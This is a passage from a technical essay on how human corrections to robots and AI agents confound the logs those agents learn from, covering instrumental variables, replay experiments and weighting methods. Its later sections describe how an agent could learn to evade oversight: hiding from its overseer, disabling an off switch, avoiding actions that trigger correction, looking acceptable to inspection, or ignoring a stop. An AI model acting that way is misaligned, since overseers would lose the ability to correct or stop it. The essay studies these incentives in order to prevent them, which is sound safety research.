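φ̄(s, a) = Σᵤ P(u | s, a) φ(s, a, u)

This average can change when the agent's policy does. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips up a ramp that is icy half the time. At the bottom, the overseer stops 400 of the icy trips and 100 of the dry ones, so 100 icy and 400 dry trips reach the middle. There the overseer stops every icy trip, or 20% of the trips that got that far. If the robot then learns to enter the ramp by a side door above the first check, all 1,000 trips will reach the middle, 500 of them icy, and the overseer will stop 50% of all trips there. The robot's readings and actions in the middle are the same as before, so a forecast from the log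 would still be 20%, and the set of policies that seem to avoid stops could be wrong.

The tests with noisy overseers don't cover this problem, because their needless stops fall on good flights at random. An overseer who can see ice stops the trips most likely to fail, so the log contains few complete icy trips and the agent has little chance to learn what happens on them. Late stops are also a separate problem, because their cause is still in the agent's own record, a few steps back.

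A policy that avoids stops would also avoid the ramp on dry days if another route led to fewer stops. To use the ramp only when it is safe, the robot would need some way to detect ice or ask the overseer.

### When people step in

A robot that works alone has to recognize when a person would have corrected it. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily it can learn the wrong moments. People supervised a humanoid robot in three tasks that need precision, such as stacking cups, and nudged its arm with a hand controller when necessary. The researchers trained one trigger on what the robot recorded during the corrections and another on the five time steps before each correction began. In ten runs without human help, the first trigger never fired and the second fired in every run.

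During a correction, the person has already moved the robot into states it never reaches alone, so the first trigger had learned to detect human help. The insulin records had a similar fault because their time steps were coarse.

A trigger that fires in every run may still fire at the wrong time. In runs held back from training, the better trigger caught 17 of 36 corrections on the task of inserting a marker into a groove. It may have missed the other 19 because they depended on things only the person noticed, or equally because it was trained on only eight to ten runs per task. Singh and colleagues also warn that a trigger may depend on the habits of whoever supplied the corrections. The experiment is therefore evidence about which moments to learn from, but not about whether people had reasons for their corrections that were missing from the recorded data.

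One robot experiment supports learning more from the timing of a correction than from the correction itself. The robot succeeded in 11 of 36 trials when it copied people's nudges, and in 12 of 36 with no correction. It succeeded in 27 when it used the nudges only to decide when to adjust and in which directions, and found the adjustments by trial and error.

In *Q-OIL*, the eight-person study in which takeovers followed slow progress, the actions just before a takeover were about as good, compared with the best available action, as those at other times. The researchers therefore model the overseer as reacting to recent progress, and as more likely to step in when

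V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

where V is the value of the robot's situation and k is the number of steps the person looks back. Simulated overseers that followed this rule ranked six learning algorithms in exactly the same order as the real participants did. A rule like the one Luo and colleagues used, which looks only at the current action, agreed less well. Since the study had few participants and the researchers fitted k and δ to their behaviour, the perfect match may not hold for other people or tasks.

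Such takeovers depend on more than the current state and action, but the record may still contain the reason. The study did not test what people do when they know something the robot's sensors can't detect.

*Q-OIL* uses takeovers in nearly the opposite way to Luo and colleagues. It gives the agent a bonus for actions the human took, as a hint about what to try. The bonus could also make the agent value the mistakes that led to a takeover, so a separate estimate of long-term value excludes the bonus. Treating the human's action only as a hint makes sense because robots often ended up with a different solution that worked about as well, such as grasping an object from the other side.

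Timing can sometimes reveal part of what the overseer knows. In the experiments of Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, people corrected a robot arm by hand. The researchers trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the arm's path and the place where it was supposed to go. They then ran the model in reverse to infer the goal g from the time of the correction t:

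P(g | t, path) ∝ P(t | g, path)

Suppose the arm is moving towards a shelf, and the model gives a 2% chance of a correction at this moment if the shelf is the right goal and 10% if the table is. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, a correction makes the table five times as likely as the shelf. Timing improved the robot's guess about the goal at the start of a correction. It added little once the person had moved the arm and let go, because the release point was already informative.

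Among the studies of people, this one is the most relevant to hidden reasons, because the person knows the goal and the robot hasn't been given it. To infer a reason from a correction, the model needed training examples in which the researchers knew the goal, and it had to assume that people would keep stepping in for the same reasons. That assumption may not hold as robots improve. Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent.

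## Which clinical remedies carry over to corrected agents

Some clinical remedies are easier to use on corrected agents than on patients, because engineers can run the same episode twice, ignore a correction in simulation to see what happens, and ask the overseer why the correction was necessary. Others are harder, because an agent can change how often people correct it, and because a correction can give the agent information about what people want as well as change what happens. Few researchers seem to have tried these remedies on logs of human corrections, so much of the case for and against them is inferred from medicine and arithmetic.

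### Letting chance decide

Engineers could simulate the delivery robot on its icy ramp and have the simulator ignore a random half of the overseer's attempts to correct it. The comparison would include only episodes in which the overseer attempted a correction, so every episode would have the indication, as every patient in the PAC-Man trial did. With the failure rates used earlier, corrections would lower the failure rate by 8.4 percentage points, and engineers would need about 460 attempted corrections in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that benefit.

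A robot on a real ramp should obey every stop. If its mistakes are easy to undo, engineers could randomize prompts that ask the overseer to check on it, or assign overseers to robots at random. The overseer still makes every decision, and the prompt serves as an instrumental variable. The prompt must change how often the overseer corrects the robot but not how well. An alarm that startles people into hasty takeovers would fail that condition.

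*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested interventions at random moments on a language model that answered questions requiring several facts. The model succeeded 57.0% of the time when left alone, 48.3% with interventions at a random fifth of its steps, and 41.7% with interventions at a random half. The moments were random, so hidden reasons for intervening can't explain the drop, and the interventions must have caused failures. A learner that sees corrected episodes fail therefore can't assume that confounding explains the failures. But people don't step in at random moments, so the test doesn't measure the effect of their corrections.

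A better test replays the same moment with and without the correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) ran this test with AI systems as both workers and supervisors. Small language models handled refunds, recalls and damage reports for a simulated online shop. Five models then each supervised the same 87 recorded runs, 62 of which were heading for failure. A supervisor could replace one action per run, just before a step that couldn't be undone, without seeing how the run ended. The researchers then restored the shop to its state at that moment and let the worker continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from the worker's original action.

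The supervisors stepped in on 59 to 62 of the 62 failing runs but on only 1 to 8 of the other 25. On the failing runs, they raised the success rate by 31 to 46 points. A naive learner comparing corrected and uncorrected runs would still have concluded that they did harm. For the supervisor with the best results, about half of the corrected runs would have ended well, compared with 23 of the 26 it left alone. (The rough estimate of half assumes that the worker alone would have recovered 3.5% of the time, as in the researchers' earlier checks.) *CANDID* (2026), on agents that operate computers, similarly warns that its automatic overrides mostly affect runs that are already stuck, which may fail even when the override is sensible.

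The replay experiment exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers kept only runs that reliably succeeded or reliably failed. It also doesn't test hidden reasons, because the supervisors reacted to the worker's own record, and a learner with that record could have adjusted for what they saw. No published study seems to have measured how much human overseers' hidden reasons distort a log of their corrections. Replay would suit such a study well, because restoring a simulated ramp also restores any ice that nobody recorded.

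### Strict and lenient overseers

An overseer's strictness could serve as an instrumental variable, as doctors' preference for coxibs did. Suppose chance assigns 1,000 trips to a lenient overseer and 1,000 to a strict one, and half of each set are icy. The lenient overseer corrects 400 icy trips and 100 dry ones, as before, and the strict one corrects 450 and 250. The failure rate is 19.8% under the lenient overseer and 19.0% under the strict one. The 200 extra corrections therefore prevent eight failures, so each lowers the risk of failure by an average of 4 percentage points. This estimate is correct for trips where the two overseers disagree, but corrections help more on trips that both would correct.

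Random assignment makes the trips comparable, but the overseers' corrections can still differ in quality. If the strict overseer is slightly clumsier, and each of their corrections adds 2 points of risk, their 700 corrections cause 14 more failures. The formula attributes all 14 to the 200 extra corrections, so correcting the robot now appears to raise the risk by 3 points.

In an extreme case from the replay experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol made 65 corrections and Gemini 3.8 Flash made 61 on the same 87 runs, but Sol's corrections produced about 19 extra successes and Gemini's about 28. If an analyst used strictness as an instrument here, each of Sol's four extra corrections would appear to have ruined more than two successful runs, which is impossible. The two models differed much more in how they corrected than in how often they did. On failing runs, 81% of Sol's corrections made the worker read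 something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. Sol also tended to step in earlier, which left the worker more chances to repeat its mistake.

Human overseers vary too. In *Q-OIL*, some participants' corrections improved on the robot's action more often than others', and 30% of all takeovers left the robot further from its goal. An analyst who wants to use overseers' strictness would need many of them, random assignment and a separate measure of how well each one corrects.

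*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compared nine rules for overriding a language-model agent that uses software tools. The more often a rule intervened, the worse the agent tended to do (correlation −0.77), but the paper doesn't conclude that frequency was the only cause. A cleaner comparison used one controller with and without a limit on repeated overrides. Adding the limit cut the intervention rate from 93% to 23%, and the agent went from doing worse than it did alone to doing better.

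### Comparing two kinds of correction

An active-comparator design would compare two kinds of correction, such as stops and takeovers, instead of corrected and uncorrected episodes, so that the overseer saw a reason to act in both groups. The log has to include the kind of correction and the robot's state just before it. The comparison can show which kind of correction works better, but not whether the robot would have managed alone. It also fails if urgency determines which correction the overseer uses, as when a safety driver steers around a distant obstacle but brakes for a near one.

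In one part of Canale and Soulis's study, models diagnosed runs after they had failed. Corrections that made the worker read something it had skipped raised the success rate by 41.1 points, and corrections that redid the faulty step raised it by 46.5. Replay removed the bias from each figure but not from the comparison between them, because the two kinds of correction were used on different runs.

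### Bounds and the overseer's choice

Liao and colleagues note that without randomization or an instrument, the log generally doesn't determine the effect of an action. An analyst can only bound it. The arithmetic is the same for the robot's 1,000 trips as for the 1,000 patients. With a sensitivity parameter of 4, the ranges for correcting every trip and correcting none overlap too much to rank the two policies.

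Engineers can measure the parameter, which is better than guessing it by comparison with recorded facts. They can show overseers simulated ramps, some of them icy, and count how often the overseers correct each kind of trip. An overseer who corrects 80% of icy trips and 20% of dry ones has a parameter of 4. The result carries over only if people supervise real robots the same way they supervise simulated ones.

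Recorded facts may leave much of an overseer's behaviour unexplained. The rule in *Q-OIL* that uses slow progress to predict takeovers correctly predicted 61% of them in held-out data, but only 18% of its predictions were right. Hidden reasons, delays, habits and chance could each account for some of the rest. Ice lasts for a whole trip and an overseer can step in at any moment, so bounds that allow a hidden influence at every step would soon become too wide to use. An analyst might do better to treat each trip as one decision, either corrected or not.

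As with doctors, keeping the overseer's choice as an input requires the overseer to be present for every decision and to choose before seeing what the agent would do. The choice is worth having if corrections, like the drug in the altered example, help in some cases (icy ramps) but do harm in others (dry ones).

In medicine, the best rule sometimes reverses the doctor's choice. A robot that did the same would carry on when its overseer told it to stop. It might do so because of the same misleading log, so designers have good reason to allow only rules that accept every correction and treat it as a sign of danger elsewhere. Such rules would lose some performance when the overseer is often wrong. The agent may also know things that the overseer doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that has inspected its workspace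 and a software agent that has read the code. If the agent told the overseer what it had found before they chose, their choice would be more informative.

### Facts in the log that the agent won't have

Sometimes the overseer's reason is in the training log, but the agent can't observe it when it acts. For example, the overseer stops to look and writes "ice on ramp", but the robot has no ice sensor. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for this situation. A hospital has the same problem if its records include patients' social and economic circumstances but the law forbids software from using them.

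Suppose every correction switches the robot to a slow crawl, and engineers want to know how often it would fail if it always crawled. Let X be what the robot sees, U the logged facts it won't have, π its new policy and b the rule that produced the log. For one decision, the weight is

w = π(A | X) / b(A | X, U)

and for a series of decisions the weights multiply:

W = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | what the agent has seen so far) / b(aₜ | everything logged so far)

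U can't appear in the numerator, because the robot can't act on it. It has to stay in the denominator, because the overseer did. Engineers often delete columns that won't be available later, which removes U from both. For the 1,000 trips, this changes the forecasts as follows:

| Use of the ice note | Forecast failure rate if the robot always crawls | Forecast if it never crawls |
|---|---|---|
| In the denominator only | 18% | 24% |
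| In neither | 25.2% | 14.4% |

The top row is correct. As with the patients, weighting each icy trip at a crawl by 1.25 and each dry one by 5 restores the even mix of icy and dry ramps. Without the note, every trip gets a weight of 2, so icy trips still account for most of the weight among trips at a crawl.

The algebra shows where the bias comes from. With U in the denominator, the overseer's probability cancels among trips with the same X and U:

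E[w · Y | X, U] = Σₐ π(a | X) · E[Yᵃ | X, U]

Averaging this over U uses the share of icy trips among all trips, which is half. If U is in neither place, the result is

E[w · Y | X] = Σₐ π(a | X) · E[Y | A = a, X]

The last term averages over only the trips on which the overseer chose a. 80% of the trips at a crawl were icy, so the forecast attributes the danger of ice to crawling. To avoid the same error in fitted Q-evaluation, the analyst estimates the value of each action from everything logged, then averages these values using action probabilities that depend only on what the agent sees. Kim and colleagues combine this method with the weights in a doubly robust estimate.

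When a person and a robot share control, b describes both of them. In the notation of *Q-OIL*,

b(a) = g · π_h(a) + (1 − g) · π_θ(a)

where g is the chance that the person steps in, π_h is how the person then acts and π_θ is the robot's own policy. Engineers know π_θ if they saved the version that was running at the time, which is an advantage over hospitals, but they still have to estimate g and π_h from the full log.

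Kim and colleagues tested the new method on simulated data with 20 facts available to the agent and three withheld from it. When the withheld facts had no influence, the new method did about as well as the usual one, which deletes them. As their influence grew, the usual method learned worse policies, and its 95% confidence intervals usually missed the true value. The new method's policies stayed close to those of a learner that could use every fact.

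An analyst can also use the log to estimate how much a missing fact would help the agent. The analyst uses half the data to learn one policy with the fact and one without it, then compares their estimated values on the other half. If crawling helps on every ramp, the robot should always crawl and gains nothing from an ice sensor, although the analyst needed the ice note to learn this. If crawling instead raises the failure rate on dry ramps from 8% to 12%, the best policy fails 21% of the time without a sensor and 19% with one, so the sensor prevents 20 failures per thousand trips.

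A simulator of Alzheimer's disease showed the opposite pattern. Policies learned with and without correcting for confounding had similar values, so confounding mattered little for learning. But knowing the patient's disease subtype at the time of treatment clearly improved decisions, while a cognitive test score and four biomarkers added almost nothing.

The method assumes that the log contains every reason that matters, so it can't help with an impression that the overseer never recorded. It also requires every action to have some chance of being taken in every situation. An overseer who corrects every icy trip leaves no record of what happens on icy trips without a correction. The overseer should write the note before learning the outcome, since a note written after a crash may mention ice that nobody had noticed at the time.

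### Corrections that tell the agent something

Unlike a treatment, a correction can be an instruction as well as an intervention. An overseer might stop a delivery robot from taking a shortcut through a room where people are sleeping, which makes the delivery late. If the log records only whether deliveries arrive on time, even a perfect experiment would show that such corrections reduce recorded success. The overseer is still right to make them, because they also care about not disturbing the sleepers, which the log leaves out.

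*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording each role of human supervision separately. Taking control can prevent harm, a corrective action shows the robot what to do, an audit determines whether the robot succeeded, and an approval authorizes a change. The remedies from medicine suit corrections that prevent harm, but applying them to an instruction would treat the overseer's wishes as a cause of failure.

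Overseers can also give reasons for their corrections. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, asked people to describe the cause of each correction, such as a mug about to hit a coffee machine. An AI model turned the description and the recorded movements into a rule about when the problem arises and what to avoid. Software then checked that the rule scored the robot's behaviour before the takeover as worse than the human's correction and would have raised an alarm before the person stepped in.

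On a simulated coffee mug task, the robot reached 84% success after eight corrections, while a robot that learned by copying the corrective actions reached 28% after about three times as many. In another test, a rule learned from one correction prevented the same collision in all ten new scenes. The two approaches also differed in how they changed the robot's behaviour, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. The rules can describe only where things are, not forces or physical properties that the robot can't observe. If an overseer said "ice", an engineer would understand the correction, but this robot still couldn't tell which ramps were icy.

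An overseer's hidden reason may also be a false belief. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked 211 people to help plan a game character's route past dangerous cliffs. They randomly assigned participants to read that the ground near the edges was either stable or slippery. Participants then chose between routes, dragged a planned route into a new shape, or placed obstacles to stop the character and make it replan. Everyone had the same goal, but in all three games, those who had read that the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the edges.

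The researchers also asked participants how dangerous the edge seemed. They estimated that the change in this belief shifted people's feedback by about 0.6 standard deviations in a grassy setting and 0.3 in an icy one. Because the study randomized only what people read, and not what they came to believe, these two estimates are less secure than the overall effect of the text. Most participants were students, and none saw the character move, so they couldn't learn from experience. An agent that assumed they knew how slippery the ground was could mistake a fear of slipping for a dislike of short routes.

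Suppose the overseer corrects half the robot's trips on hunches about ice that are unrelated to where the ice is. Corrected and uncorrected trips are equally icy, and the corrected ones fail 18% of the time while the uncorrected ones fail 24% of the time, so the naive learner estimates the effect of corrections correctly. But an agent that takes every correction as a sign of danger will learn to treat safe ramps as dangerous. Using the overseer's choice as information works best when the overseer knows something about the ice, which is also when the naive comparison is most misleading.

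### An agent that affects its own supervision

Unlike an illness, an agent can learn to avoid correction, because its behaviour affects which situations it meets and how closely people watch it. Improvement alone can also change the correction log. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a robot-training method in which people intervene often at first and less as the robot gets better. Corrected episodes then come mostly from the period when the robot was worst, which makes corrections look harmful. An analyst can adjust for this because the stage of training is recorded.

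The agent might also learn to steer clear of its overseer. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied when reinforcement learning gives an agent a reason to do so. The agent could move to places where the overseer can't see it or disable an off switch in advance. It could also choose actions that don't trigger a correction, or make itself look acceptable to an overseer who inspects its internal workings. Whether it has a reason to do any of this depends on how it learns:

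| How the method judges a policy or action | Effect of corrections on what the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Total reward of the whole policy, run under supervision | It has reason to avoid corrections that cost it reward |
| Reward plus the value of the best next action (Q-learning) | It learns as though nobody will correct it |
| Reward plus the value of the next action it would itself choose | It learns as though nobody will correct it |
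| Reward plus the value of the next action that actually occurs, including corrections | It has reason to seek situations where corrections cost it less |

An agent that ignores corrections has no incentive to resist them, but it also won't protect itself from damage that changes its actions, such as a broken motor.

### Two opposite errors

The mistake an agent is likely to learn from the log depends on how the overseer chooses which episodes to correct. If the overseer corrects only some of the episodes that look alike to the agent, the corrected ones are more often dangerous, so corrections appear to cause failure. If the overseer corrects every episode of some kind, the agent never sees what happens without help, so the situation looks safe, as asthma did in the pneumonia records. The same agent can make both mistakes, the first on an icy ramp where the overseer sometimes takes over and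 the second at a busy crossing where the overseer always does.

Both mistakes can also arise within a single episode. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), a paper on training robots that follow natural-language instructions, describes how this happens when the learner credits the final result to every step. If the episode succeeds after a human takes over, the learner rewards the errors that made the takeover necessary, and if it fails, the learner penalizes the human's correction. To avoid this, the paper applies the result only to what the robot does after the human hands back control.

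Other methods draw the boundary differently. *TORL-VLA* (2026) does not credit the robot's earlier actions for success after a takeover. At 165 logged moments just before a takeover, the trained robot's new choices scored better than its original ones, but the scores came from the method's own estimates. *Q-OIL* keeps a separate estimate that excludes its bonus for human actions. In a small navigation test without that estimate, the bonus spread to the steps before the human actions until the agent got stuck.

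The exact boundary can matter a lot. *ROVE* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to erase a whiteboard, and it succeeded 80% of the time when the penalty for needing help came after the person had settled into control. Success fell to 65% when the learner looked further ahead, and to 50% when it also moved the penalty to the start of the takeover. But relabelling the steps of an episode doesn't reveal a hidden reason for a correction, so a learner can assign credit correctly on every trip and still not know which ramps were icy.

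### When an agent would avoid or rely on correction

No experiment seems to have tested whether confounded logs make agents avoid their overseers, so what follows is inference from the invented figures and Langlois and Everitt's analysis.

An agent that seeks good outcomes has a reason to avoid correction if it believes corrections cause failure, considers them when it plans, and can influence whether they happen. It would form that belief from the log of 1,000 trips, and acting on it would raise the failure rate from 19.8% under supervision to 24%. If it learned by running whole policies, it would eventually notice the 24%, but only after avoiding its overseer for many trips.

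Q-learning removes the agent's incentive to hide from the overseer but doesn't correct its false belief about crawling. Langlois and Everitt assume that corrections depend only on the agent's policy and the state it is in, which isn't true if the overseer can see ice and the agent can't. A Q-learning agent trained on the 1,000 trips would have no reason to avoid the overseer, but it would never choose to crawl by itself. A better estimate of what crawling does would fix that, but it wouldn't help with an agent that avoids corrections because they really do slow it down or reduce its reward, like the lander that learned to stay in the air.

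The opposite error gives an agent a reason to rely on correction. Suppose the overseer always takes over at the busy crossing, where 2% of trips fail with help and 30% would fail without it. Another route needs no help and fails on 5% of trips. An agent that counts the overseer's response as part of the situation will choose the crossing, which is safer while the overseer is there. Once the overseer misses more than about 11% of the crossings, the other route is safer. The agent may cause this itself by sending more trips through the crossing than one person can watch.

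An agent that ignores corrections doesn't count on rescue, but it has no data on crossing alone, so its estimate is a guess and can be too pessimistic. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that agents can become overcautious when a safety system keeps them out of some situations, and raises the possibility of lifting such protection gradually as the agent becomes safer. Engineers could start in a simulator by withholding a random share of the rescues, so that the agent gets data on what happens at the crossing when nobody steps in.
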